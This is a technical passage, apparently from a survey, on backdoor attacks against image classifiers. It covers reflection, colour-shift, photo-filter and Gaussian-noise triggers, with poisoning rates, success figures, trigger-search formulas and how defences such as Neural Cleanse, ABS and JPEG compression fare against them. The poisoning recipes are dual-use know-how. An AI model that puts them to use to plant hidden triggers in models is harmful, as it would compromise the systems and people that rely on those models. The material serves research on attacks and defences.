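Refool is a clean-label attack, so someone who checks the data sees ordinary photographs with the right labels. The harder problem is getting the network to learn the trigger, which Turner and colleagues' clean-label patch mostly failed to do. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) lists Refool among the attacks that address this problem with a specially designed, strong trigger.

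Several features of Refool probably help the attack succeed. A reflection covers much of the image and obscures some of the detail that the network would otherwise use, much as Turner and colleagues' distortions did. Natural reflections can have the same effect. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier labelled a photograph of a black bear behind a reflection as a rocking chair, with 82% confidence. The poisoned images also make up a fifth of the target class, and the attacker adds no reflections to the other classes, so a reflection is useful evidence for the target label. The search also keeps only photographs that have already worked as triggers.

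### Results by dataset

Liu and colleagues poisoned 20% of the target class in each of five small datasets, with between about 2,000 and 12,400 training images. The poisoning rates below are shares of the whole training set:

| Dataset and network | Poisoning rate | Success rate | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs, ResNet-34 | 3.16% | 91.67% | 87.40% | 86.30% |
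| Belgian traffic signs, ResNet-34 | 2.31% | 85.70% | 99.89% | 99.51% |
| Chinese traffic signs, ResNet-34 | 0.91% | 91.70% | 97.11% | 95.01% |
| Faces (PubFig), ResNet-34 | 0.57% | 81.30% | 91.31% | 91.12% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes, ResNet-34 | 3.27% | 82.11% | 91.78% | 90.32% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes, DenseNet | 3.27% | 75.16% | 93.01% | 92.63% |

Their main claim is a success rate of at least 75.16% with less than 3.27% of the training data poisoned, though the 75.16% comes from a run at exactly 3.27%. On the German signs, poisoning more of the target class raised the success rate until about 40% of the class carried reflections, and then it levelled off.

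Clean accuracy in the table drops by at most 2.1 percentage points, but every run targeted the first class in its dataset. When Liu and colleagues tried four other target classes on the German traffic signs, the attack succeeded 88% to 92% of the time, and clean accuracy fell as low as 81.29%, a loss of about six points that a user might notice.

Refool beat three earlier attacks on every dataset. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack succeeded between 46% and 79% of the time, and SIG, which adds faint stripes, between 52% and 73%. The patch succeeded only 11% to 43% of the time, far below the near-perfect results that Gu and colleagues obtained with changed labels. Liu and colleagues apparently put the patch on images of the target class too, where it is weakest, so the comparison shows that reflections suit clean-label poisoning better than patches do, not that they are stronger triggers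 in general.

### Defences against Refool

Liu and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that Refool resists them. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that a small patch can trigger, flagged none of the ResNet-34 models tested on the five datasets. Cleaning up triggered traffic-sign images at test time, with methods such as JPEG compression, left the attack's success rate at 89% or higher. Retraining on the poisoned data with mixup, which trains on mixtures of two images, left it at 87%.

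Liu and colleagues also considered a defender who knows that the trigger is a reflection. They ran a reflection-removal algorithm on the poisoned training images and trained the network again. The attack still succeeded 68% to 85% of the time on traffic signs and faces. On ImageNet, the rate fell from 82% to 37% with ResNet-34 and from 75% to 28% with DenseNet. They suggest that ImageNet photographs contain more natural noise, which makes a faint trigger easier to lose.

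Later work disagrees most about fine-tuning on clean data as a defense. In Liu and colleagues' test, Refool still succeeded more than 60% of the time after 15 epochs of fine-tuning, while the success rate of Turner and colleagues' attack dropped to 20% after one epoch. Liu and colleagues argued that reflections are harder to erase than random patterns because they are a natural kind of feature.

Li, Lyu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *Reflection Backdoor*, obtained a very different result on German traffic signs. Refool started at 95.16%. Fine-tuning reduced it to 14.38%, NAD to 3.18%, and fine-pruning only to 63.49%. They report 8.76% for both mixup and another defence, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

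The results on fine-tuning most likely disagree because one group fine-tuned much more aggressively than the other. Liu and colleagues changed only the network's last layer, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Li, Lyu and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and also cropped, flipped and partly covered the clean images. Refool survives gentle fine-tuning, but its reputation for resisting defences is partly due to tests that used weak repairs. There is also evidence against the idea that reflections are especially hard to erase, because the more aggressive fine-tuning left a blended random pattern with a success rate of 36.6%, although that test used a different dataset.

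### One picture or many

The two triggers differ mainly in what the network has to learn. A blend uses the same picture every time, and other patterns had no effect on DeepID. Refool varies both the picture and the way it is reflected.

On the Chinese traffic signs, the network generalised beyond the reflections it was trained on. Liu and colleagues poisoned 0.91% of the 2,028 training images, or about 18, so at most about 18 of the 200 reflections could have appeared in training. At test time they drew from all 200, and the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time. The network must have learned something that the reflections have in common, such as added light or doubled edges. This makes the trigger flexible, but a real reflection could also set off the backdoor by accident.

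Using varied reflections does not guarantee success. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, reused the reflection formula on two models that answer questions about driving scenes. In 10% of the training examples, they overlaid pictures of people, vehicles or birds on the front camera's view and put a long irrelevant passage before the correct answer, aiming to slow the model down. The success rate ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the model, the reflected object and the added text. The attack may have often failed partly because they chose reflections at random within each type of object instead of searching for effective ones, but the task, the models and the other five camera views also differ from the original setting.

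A simplified Refool with one fixed reflection is a much bigger departure from the original. If the kernel is the number 0.1, the poisoned image is x + 0.1·x_R, while a blend of the same picture at the same ratio is 0.9·x + 0.1·x_R. The only difference is that the blend dims the original image by a tenth. A blurred or doubled reflection would look less like a blend, but the network could still learn it as a single fixed pattern. Jiang and colleagues tested a simplified version like this on restoration networks, using the same picture and a ratio of 0.1 for both it and the blend. Such a test leaves out Refool's varied reflections, its search for effective ones and its correct labels, so it is evidence about fixed overlays more than about Refool.

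## Colour and filter triggers: recolouring the whole image

Colour and filter triggers change only the colours of an image. They add no patch or second picture, and every object keeps its shape and place. People recognise objects mainly by shape, so a recoloured photograph of a bird can still pass for an ordinary one.

### One shift for every pixel

Jiang, Li and colleagues introduced the colour trigger in *Color Backdoor* (2023), a year before they tried it on image-to-image networks. A colour image stores each pixel as three numbers, and the trigger adds the same three numbers to every pixel:

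p′ = p + t

where p is the original pixel and t is the shift. In the RGB colour space, the three numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue. With t = (20, 5, 10), a brick-red pixel of (150, 60, 50) becomes (170, 65, 60), and a sky-blue pixel of (110, 160, 220) becomes (130, 165, 230). The whole picture gets slightly brighter and redder. Values stop at 255, so a red value of 245 can only rise by 10.

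The attacker can also convert the image to another colour space, add the shift there and convert it back. HSV, for example, describes a pixel by its hue (an angle on the colour wheel), saturation and brightness. Adding 30° to the hue turns pure red, (255, 0, 0), into orange, (255, 128, 0), and pure blue, (0, 0, 255), into violet, (128, 0, 255), but leaves grey unchanged. Unlike an RGB shift, which adds the same amount to every pixel, an HSV shift changes each pixel's RGB values by an amount that depends on its original colour. Jiang and colleagues tested six colour spaces and used LUV, which separates lightness from colour, for most of their experiments.

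Photographs differ a lot in average colour, so a network probably can't recognise the shift from the average alone. It may also use the deepest shadows, which are no longer black after an upward shift in RGB.

### Searching for a good shift

A large colour shift is easy to learn but makes photographs look unreal, while a small one may be too faint to learn. Jiang and colleagues searched for the shift that a network learns most easily while limiting how visibly the image changes. They assumed the attacker supplies a poisoned dataset but knows nothing about the victim's model, so they used a different network, called the surrogate, in its place. For a ResNet-18 victim, they used AlexNet, an older and simpler design.

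To score a candidate shift, they trained the surrogate on poisoned data for five epochs and measured its loss on the poisoned examples:

O(t) = Σ CE(f(x + t), target)

Here f is the surrogate and CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is low when the model gives the target class a high probability. A low score means the surrogate quickly learned to associate the shift with the target class. The choice of surrogate made little difference. In *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, the journal version of the work, Jiang and colleagues paired four surrogates with three victim networks on CIFAR-10, and the attack success rate was between 97% and 98.1% for every pair.

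Visible change is limited by the three measures of image similarity, averaged over the poisoned images: the PSNR between the clean and triggered versions must be at least 20 dB, the SSIM at least 0.9 and the LPIPS distance at most 0.02. A candidate that breaks a limit gets a penalty based on how far it misses, so a PSNR of 18 dB counts as a miss of 2. Candidates within all three limits rank above the rest and are ordered by loss, lowest first. The others are ordered by penalty, also lowest first.

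The PSNR limit is loose. 20 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 25.5 brightness levels out of 255, which is the most a 10% blend can change any pixel.

The search itself uses particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the scores. It starts with 200 random shifts and moves each one for 20 rounds, according to

v ← 0.1·v + 2r₁·(own best − t) + 2r₂·(overall best − t)

t ← t + v

where v is the candidate's current velocity and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each candidate drifts towards the best shift it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found.

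On CIFAR-10 the swarm search took 1.79 hours for about 4,000 evaluations. That is less than two seconds each, so the surrogate's training runs must have been very small or done in parallel. The swarm's main advantage is speed, since trying shifts on a regular grid took three times as long but found a more effective trigger on three of the four datasets.

### Success rates and clean accuracy

Jiang and colleagues changed the labels of the poisoned images and used a poisoning rate of 5%. These are the results in LUV, with the success rate of a randomly chosen shift for comparison:

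| Dataset | Success, searched shift | Success, random shift | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.55% | 92.02% | 90.05% | 89.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.27% | 83.54% | 66.86% | 65.86% |
| German traffic signs | 99.70% | 91.33% | 93.33% | 93.36% |
| ImageNet | 98.16% | 87.09% | 71.67% | 69.11% |

The search added 5 to 13 percentage points, so most of the trigger's strength comes from the uniform shift. This matters for reuse because an attacker who copies a fixed shift to a new task skips the search.

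At a poisoning rate of 3%, the searched shift still succeeded at least 93% of the time on every dataset. Increasing the rate to 10% raised success to about 99% or more, but clean accuracy fell by more than five points on both ImageNet and the traffic signs. Success also varied with the colour space, and *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) gives rates from 82.95% for YCbCr on CIFAR-100 to 99.70% for LUV on the traffic signs.

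The same appendix tests two variations. The first uses greyscale images, where the shift is a single number that changes the brightness. It succeeded more than 99% of the time on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. In the second, the attackers shone an iPhone's flashlight on objects before photographing them, and the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time. A flashlight doesn't change every pixel equally, so this test shows that lighting can act as a trigger, but not that a uniform shift works in the physical world.

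### Why compression barely affects the shift

Jiang and colleagues tested whether processing the test images would disable the trigger. DeepSweep fine-tunes the model on altered images and alters the test images too. ShrinkPad shrinks each test image by two pixels and pads it with black. The third defence was JPEG compression at 75% quality. The success rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Trigger | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad | JPEG |
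|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.98% | 54.64% | 75.20% | 41.56% |
| Blend | 96.03% | 53.20% | 17.25% | 16.72% |
| Refool | 92.47% | 86.37% | 93.51% | 44.57% |
| Photo filter | 99.14% | 85.56% | 92.57% | 23.16% |
| Colour shift | 97.55% | 87.64% | 93.61% | 96.89% |

Only the colour shift survived all three. JPEG mostly discards fine detail and keeps the average colour of each small block of pixels, which is what a uniform shift changes. Jiang and colleagues partly credit their search, but it never tested candidates against compression, so the use of a uniform colour shift is the more likely explanation.

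The photo filter's failure under JPEG is more surprising, because a filter also recolours large areas smoothly. Some filters sharpen the image as well, and the network may have learned to rely on that fine detail. The failure was less extreme on traffic signs, where JPEG left the filter at 40%, the blend at 71%, the patch at 93% and the colour shift at 99%.

The colour trigger also got past several backdoor defences. Neural Cleanse, which searches each class for a small patch that triggers it, gave the backdoored model an anomaly index below its detection threshold of 2. Fine-pruning never brought the attack success rate below the clean accuracy. STRIP, which overlays other pictures on a test image and flags the image if the prediction stays the same, also failed. A patch often survives such an overlay, but mixing in pictures with normal colours dilutes the colour shift, so the prediction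 changes as it does for a clean image.

### What a photo filter does

A filter trigger applies a ready-made photo effect to the whole image. The Nashville filter makes a picture yellowish and increases its contrast. Gotham turns it black and white, with high contrast and a bluish tone. Kelvin adds a warm orange glow, and the 1977 filter gives the picture a faded, rosy look.

Most such filters start with a tone curve, which maps each brightness level to a new one. For example, a curve might increase contrast by darkening pixels from 64 to 40 and brightening others from 192 to 215. If the curve is a straight line between those points, a pixel of 128 stays almost the same. With separate curves for red, green and blue, the filter can also make shadows bluer and highlights yellower.

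A tint mixes a single colour into the image, like a blend trigger whose second picture is one plain colour. A vignette darkens the corners by multiplying the pixel values there by a number below 1. At a factor of 0.7, a pixel value of 200 drops by 60, while a value of 50 drops by only 15. Some filters also sharpen the image, so each pixel's new value depends on its neighbours.

Some versions of these filters add a frame, which is a large patch because it overwrites the same pixels in every image. A network trained on framed images could learn the frame instead of the recolouring, so results for a framed filter may not apply to the same filter without its frame.

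### Scanning a network one neuron at a time

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) used the Nashville and Gotham filters to test a method for finding backdoors. They called the filters "feature space" triggers because the pixel changes differ from image to image, and the fixed pattern appears only in the features the network computes.

The filter triggers worked about as well as patches. Liu, Lee and colleagues trained models with poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50%, and on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs the average success rate was at least 98.7% for every network. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10, but by as much as 4.6 points on the traffic signs.

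Their scan, also called ABS (for Artificial Brain Stimulation), assumes that a backdoor depends heavily on at least one neuron. It needs the trained model and as few as one clean image per class. It runs an image through the network, then varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records how each class's score changes. In Liu, Lee and colleagues' example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image. Raising it to about 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, enough to change the classification.

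A neuron is suspicious if it raises the output for mainly one class and does so on every image. For each neuron and class, ABS takes the smallest rise across the images. It then ranks neurons by the gap between their two largest values. Neurons for ordinary features tend to rank lower because they often raise several classes together or have this effect only on some images.

For each of the ten highest-ranked neurons, ABS looks for a change to the image that activates the neuron strongly but has little effect on the other neurons in its layer. For a patch, it searches for a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. For a filter, it searches for a set of weights that computes each new pixel from the old one and the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it. An SSIM term keeps the result similar to the original. ABS then applies the recovered trigger to images that it did not use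 in the search and counts how many the classifier assigns to the target class.

Liu, Lee and colleagues report these averages, in which "pixel triggers" means five patches and two faint patterns that cover the whole image:

| Dataset and network | ABS, pixel triggers | ABS, filters | Neural Cleanse, pixel triggers | Neural Cleanse, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 98% | 97% | 60% | 33% |
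| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 100% | 98% | 73% | 17% |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 99% | 100% | 60% | 33% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet110 | 98% | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 95% | 90% | Timed out | Timed out |

The figures for Neural Cleanse and ABS are all called detection rates, but they measure different things. The Neural Cleanse figures are the share of backdoored models in which it identified the target class, while the ABS figures are the average success rate of the triggers it recovered. A high ABS figure doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Some clean CIFAR-10 models reached 80% because the search found antler-like shapes that made them classify most images as deer. Backdoored models on that dataset scored at least 90%, so the two groups were still separable, though only narrowly in the worst cases.

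The comparison also puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage on pixel triggers, because most of them covered about 6% of the image. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, it found every trigger covering up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6% and none of the larger ones. Its low detection rates on filters are more informative, because they reflect a limit on the kind of change it can represent.

### No small pattern to find

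*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) argues that filters are harder to detect than patches because the change a filter makes depends on the underlying image and affects all of it. The study looked for outliers in the weights of 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI, a public benchmark. Models with polygon patches had scores very clearly separated from those of clean models. Models with filter triggers were a more complicated case, but the method still detected them with high accuracy.

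A search that penalises large pixel differences also moves away from a filter trigger, because, as *TOP* (2021) points out, a filter changes an image by a large amount however one adds up those differences. *TOP* instead searches for a small convolution kernel w that changes the classification when the image x becomes x + w∗x, where ∗ is convolution. The kernel can be small even when the change to the image is large, and searching for it significantly improved the detection of filter backdoors.

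A defender who searches for a mask and pattern has difficulty finding a colour shift because the search has to treat it as a change to every pixel, even though three numbers are enough to describe it.

A defender who knows which filters an attacker might use can try them. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applies each filter on a list to clean images and flags the model if it assigns most of the filtered images from one class to a single other class. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but it can miss a filter that is not on the list.

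### Gotham in a very small network

One experiment suggests that a network needs more capacity to recognise a filter than a patch or a blend. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who tampers with a finished model on a user's device. They trained a tiny network to give a large output for triggered images and almost none for clean ones. They used its weights to overwrite a narrow subnetwork of a VGG-16 classifier trained on ImageNet, and connected the subnetwork's output to the target class.

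For most triggers, a strip one channel wide was enough. For their modified version of Gotham, which included sharpening, they used three channels, and the tiny network still confused many filtered images with clean ones. Adjusting the strength of its connection to the target class gave a range of compromises between attack success and clean accuracy:

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
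|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.36% |
| Patch | 99.91% | 72.63% |
| Blend, Hello Kitty | 99.16% | 72.48% |
| Blend, random pattern | 99.62% | 72.32% |
| Gotham, strong connection | 92.36% | 63.01% |
| Gotham, medium connection | 67.82% | 67.68% |
| Gotham, weak connection | 17.97% | 70.21% |

The Gotham backdoor lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points when it reached a 92% success rate, while the patch lowered it by less than one. Even the weakest Gotham setting lowered clean accuracy more than the patch or either blend did. A tiny network can detect a fixed pattern by matching it, but Gotham's high contrast and lack of colour also occur in ordinary photographs.

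Filters can still be planted through poisoned data, where the whole network can adapt to the trigger. When Liu, Lee and colleagues used poisoning to plant the Gotham filter in a VGG16 model for ImageNet, the target class was among the model's top five predictions for 98.3% of triggered images, and top-five clean accuracy fell by only one percentage point. However, a filter may be a poor choice for a small network.

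### Ordinary editing and colour augmentation

People often edit the colours of photographs, so a user could trigger a colour or filter backdoor by accident. The network may also respond to a much simpler change than the attacker intended. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a backdoor on images that a generator network had altered to look as if taken at sunset. A plain purplish filter also activated it, because the tint alone had been enough to identify the poisoned images.

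To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model on images with such simple changes and correct labels, until it responded to subtler features. Neither Neural Cleanse nor ABS detected the resulting models. The method requires control over training, so an attacker who only supplies data cannot use it.

Editing the test image can also cancel the trigger. Jiang and colleagues added a random colour shift to each test image in 50 repeated runs. The attack's success rate fell sharply only when the shift happened to point in the opposite direction to the trigger. In other runs it stayed high or rose, and clean accuracy fell too. They later proposed converting test images to greyscale and recolouring them with another network. This would remove a tint but not a change in brightness, and in their tests on greyscale images, brightness alone could carry a backdoor.

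Colour augmentation randomly changes the colours of training images. Training on many recoloured images with correct labels should make colour a less reliable clue for the network. Jiang and colleagues varied hue and saturation by up to 30% during training. The trigger's success rate fell most in HSV, the colour space that the augmentation disturbs, from 94% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 93% to 80% on CIFAR-100. In LUV it fell to 91% and 88%, respectively. The backdoor may have survived partly because changes to hue and saturation leave brightness in place.

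Colour augmentation therefore weakened the trigger on these classifiers but did not disable it, whereas the colour trigger failed on a super-resolution model trained with such augmentation.

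## Gaussian noise triggers

A Gaussian noise trigger adds random speckle to the whole image:

T(x) = clip(x + n), with n drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here x is the original image and n holds one random number for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise therefore brightens about as many pixels as it darkens. Jiang and colleagues used σ = 20 brightness levels out of 255 on image-to-image networks. At that strength, about two-thirds of the values change by less than 20 levels, and about one in 20 changes by more than 40.

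Clipping sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. It almost never affects a mid-grey pixel, but a white pixel cannot get any brighter, so only the half of the noise that darkens it has an effect. At σ = 20, white areas end up about 8 levels darker on average and black areas about 8 levels brighter. This shift gives the network an extra clue in very bright or very dark images.

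### Fixed noise and fresh noise

Two triggers fit this formula. With fixed noise, the attacker draws n once and adds the same noise to every poisoned image. With fresh noise, the attacker draws a new n for each image, so the poisoned images share only the noise's strength and texture. People would struggle to tell the two triggers apart, but a network has to learn a different feature for each.

A network can detect fixed noise in the same way as a blend, with a weighted sum of the pixels whose weights match the pattern. If the weights are n itself, and ignoring clipping, a triggered image gives

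n·(x + n) = n·x + n·n

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so at σ = 5 the trigger's contribution, n·n, is about 77,000. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 across photographs, the photograph's contribution, n·x, typically varies by about 17,000. The trigger therefore stands out clearly, even though it barely changes any single pixel. This advantage grows with image size, from 4.6 times the typical variation at 32 × 32 to about 18 times at 128 × 128.

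Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, worked out which fixed pattern should stand out most. They measured how far a pattern δ, added at strength α, separates triggered images from clean ones:

separation = (α²/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The matrix Σ describes how clean images vary, and its inverse gives the most weight to changes that are rare in them. If photographs vary by 50 levels in one direction and by 5 in another, the same shift counts 100 times as much in the second. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so the best pattern under the paper's assumptions is a checkerboard, where every pixel differs from its neighbours. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images with correct labels gave a success rate of 95.72%, although no training pixel changed by more than 10 levels. Gaussian noise also makes neighbouring pixels differ, though less consistently, which helps explain why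 a faint fixed pattern can be a strong trigger.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a trigger similar to fixed Gaussian noise in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*. They added the same random pattern of +m and −m values to every poisoned image and clipped the result. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Belgian traffic signs, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points.

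Matching doesn't work for noise that is newly drawn for each image, because a new pattern is as likely to give a negative sum as a positive one. The network has to measure the strength of the noise instead. A convolutional network can do this with ordinary operations, such as subtracting each pixel from its neighbour, setting negative results to zero and averaging over the image. On a plain surface, this average is about 2.8 at σ = 5 and 5.6 at σ = 10. Fur, grass and other fine textures also raise the average, so the network has to distinguish noise from detail.

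Shifting an image by one pixel should also affect a fixed noise trigger more than a fresh one. The shift misaligns fixed noise with the pattern the network learned, but fresh noise has the same strength at every position.

### Where the Gaussian trigger came from

In 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues blended a fixed pattern of random noise with face images instead of adding it to them. If the pattern's values were spread evenly from 0 to 255, a blend ratio of 0.2 gave the noise a standard deviation of about 15 levels, close to Jiang and colleagues' 20. Some later work, including *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), still uses this version of the blend.

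Jiang and colleagues, however, cite *Use Procedural Noise to Achieve Backdoor Attack* (Chen, Ma and Lu, 2021) as the source of their Gaussian trigger. Procedural noise comes from computer graphics, where programs use it to draw clouds, marble and similar textures. Perlin noise, the best-known kind, starts with random directions at the points of a coarse grid and fills the space between them smoothly. Neighbouring pixels therefore have similar values, whereas in Gaussian noise each pixel's value is independent of its neighbours'.

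Chen, Ma and Lu tested three types of procedural noise on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, celebrity faces and a 12-class version of ImageNet. With 5% to 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, and it withstood most of the 17 kinds of image corruption they tried. Their abstract does not mention Gaussian noise, so Jiang and colleagues' trigger differs from the one it describes, and the success rate and resistance to corruption may not apply to it. For example, smooth noise should survive blurring much better than independent speckle.

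Procedural noise can also cause errors in models without a backdoor. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports that Perlin noise changed the predictions of ordinary classifiers at least 58% of the time. Some of a procedural trigger's effect may therefore come from the noise itself rather than the backdoor, although causing any error is easier than producing one chosen class.

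Jiang and colleagues call their trigger "a specific Gaussian noise" and give only its mean and standard deviation. The word "specific" suggests the same noise pattern in every triggered image, but the mean and standard deviation would equally describe noise sampled anew for each one. The difference matters for denoisers, whose ordinary inputs already contain noise.

The name also covers triggers that work in other ways. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) optimise their trigger in *A Gaussian Noise-Based Algorithm for Enhancing Backdoor Attacks*, computing an adversarial perturbation and then adjusting its values to look less abnormal. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) fills a patch with Gaussian noise to attack a model that imitates recorded actions. The noisy patch was less effective than a plain red one at low poisoning rates, probably because it stood out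 less.

### Choosing the class by noise strength

*NoiseAttack* (Miah, Icer and colleagues, 2024) uses the strength of the noise to choose between several target classes. In its main CIFAR-10 example, the model classifies an airplane as a bird when the noise has σ = 5 and as a cat when it has σ = 10. Images from other classes should keep their correct labels whatever the noise.

They start from a clean model and fine-tune it on three kinds of data:

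- clean images with correct labels
- airplanes with noise, labelled "bird" or "cat" according to the strength
- noisy images from the other classes, with correct labels

The third group prevents the model from treating noise alone as a sign of the target class. The model has to recognise an airplane, detect the noise and estimate its strength. The attacker needs some control over the training data and schedule but does not change the network's architecture or loss function.

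Miah and colleagues' formula uses the same random number for a pixel's red, green and blue values, so the speckle is grey. Their explanation relies on the noise having power σ² at every frequency, which is consistent with drawing new noise for each image, though they do not explicitly say they do this.

They trained every model in the table below with σ = 5 and σ = 10. The success rate is the average for the two target classes, and clean accuracy is that of the backdoored model:

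| Dataset | Network | σ at test time | Success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 5 and 13 | 93.19% | 93.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 5 and 10 | 91.28% | 89.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 5 and 13 | 92.94% | 89.20% |
| MNIST | ResNet50 | 5 and 10 | 99.64% | 99.32% |
| MNIST | VGG16 | 3 and 10 | 99.12% | 99.10% |
| MNIST | DenseNet | 5 and 10 | 99.97% | 99.65% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | ResNet50 | 5 and 12 | 86.00% | 74.10% |
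| ImageNet, 100 classes | DenseNet | 3 and 15 | 86.00% | 75.70% |

The attack worked best on MNIST, where the digits have a plain black background that doesn't hide the noise. It also worked on object detectors.

The success rates are best cases, because Miah and colleagues chose the test strengths that gave the highest rates. An attacker with a copy of the model could do the same, but one who only supplied data could not. Too much noise can turn the "bird" trigger into the "cat" trigger, whereas the blend trigger works better when the attacker makes it stronger.

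It is hard to tell how much the attack lowers clean accuracy, since the results include no unpoisoned models for comparison. ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 93.05%, and an accuracy of 90.10% without the airplane class. Miah and colleagues do not specify whether the images behind the second figure were noisy, but they must have been different from those behind the first. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so with 90.10% accuracy on the other nine, even perfect accuracy on airplanes would only have raised the overall figure to 91.1%. The 90.10% therefore probably comes from noisy images, in which case the noise lowers accuracy on the other classes by only a few points.

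The poisoning rate and the gap between the two strengths both matter. These are the success rates for airplanes with VGG16 on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoning rate | σ = 5 and 7.5 | σ = 5 and 10 | σ = 5 and 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53.0% | 46.5% | 35.2% |
| 5% | 80.6% | 87.8% | 71.7% |
| 10% | 81.4% | 91.3% | 89.4% |

At 10% poisoning, the model chose the wrong one of the two targets 12.3% of the time when the noise strengths were 5 and 7.5, and 2.8% of the time when they were 5 and 10. Adding more targets also made the strengths harder to separate. With ResNet50, the success rate fell from 97.2% for one target to 93.2% for two, 91.5% for three and 77.2% for four.

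Fixed random patterns have succeeded with far less than 1% poisoning. This does not prove that fresh noise is harder to learn, because NoiseAttack also requires the network to recognise a particular class and choose between targets.

Miah and colleagues compared the single-target version of NoiseAttack with other attacks that they had adapted to affect only one class. NoiseAttack succeeded slightly more often than the patch attack (97.2% against 96.8%) and had higher clean accuracy (91.9% against 86.9%). With a blend trigger, clean accuracy was only 76.5%. A blend had reduced clean accuracy by at most about two percentage points in Chen, Liu and colleagues' face experiments, so the adapted blend may have been a poor version of the attack.

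Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that triggers the backdoor, failed to reconstruct the noise. STRIP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same when other pictures are overlaid on the image, could not distinguish noisy images from clean ones. The noise may not be the only reason they failed, because both methods work best when a trigger affects images of every class, and this one affects only airplanes.

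### Camera noise, smoothing and denoising

Every camera adds some noise, especially in dim light. *BackdoorMBTI* (2024), a toolkit for testing defences, uses Gaussian noise to imitate the imperfections of real data. Ordinary noise is very unlikely to activate a fixed-noise trigger. In the 32 × 32 example, the trigger adds about 77,000 to the matching sum, while unrelated noise of the same strength would typically change it by only about 1,400.

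A fresh-noise trigger is easier to set off by accident, because any noise of about the right strength might activate it. The classifier could label a photo of an airplane taken at dusk as a bird, even without an attacker. Miah and colleagues did not test this, and camera noise differs from theirs because it has coloured speckle and is stronger in some parts of an image than others.

Camera noise could also change the result of an attack. The variances of independent noise add, so if an attacker adds noise of σ = 5 to an image that already has noise of σ = 8.7, the total would be √(8.7² + 5²), or about 10. The attacker might then get "cat" instead of the intended "bird".

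Smoothing should weaken both triggers. Replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a third, so σ = 10 becomes 3.3. For fixed noise, it cuts the trigger's contribution to the matching sum to about a ninth, from 77,000 to 8,500, which is less than the photograph's own variation.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues designed their pattern to avoid this. They repeat each random value across a small block of pixels, then mirror the result so that flipping the image does not change the pattern. With 4 × 4 blocks, for example, a 3 × 3 average leaves the four central pixels of each block unchanged. None of the defences they tested, which included smoothing, disabled the trigger. Huang and colleagues found that their optimised trigger still worked well after noise filtering. Neither result applies directly to independent Gaussian noise,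 and Miah and colleagues did not test smoothing or denoising.

A denoiser trained on Gaussian noise is an obvious way to remove a Gaussian trigger, but it may also damage the image. *SpeechGuard* (2026), which uses a neural network to filter triggers out of speech recordings, provides some evidence of this from audio. After filtering, the speech models recognised about 60% of recordings correctly when the trigger had been random noise, compared with 86% to 93% for environmental noise. Random noise spreads its energy more widely, so the filter removes more of the speech with it.

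Other defences use noise to remove triggers. *SemPurify* (2026) describes SampDetox, which adds noise to an image to mask the trigger, with more noise where the trigger looks most visible. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images, then restores the image. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), however, a diffusion-based defence called DataElixir reduced the success rate of a different kind of invisible trigger only from 98% to 78% on CIFAR-10 images. Independent Gaussian noise may be easier to remove, since diffusion models learn to remove it.

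## How visible the six triggers are

An attack is easier to carry out if nobody notices the trigger, either in the training data or in the images the attacker submits later. Most papers estimate visibility with PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, and a few also report tests in which people look for the trigger. The metrics and the human tests can give opposite results, especially for the patch.

### Similar PSNRs, very different images

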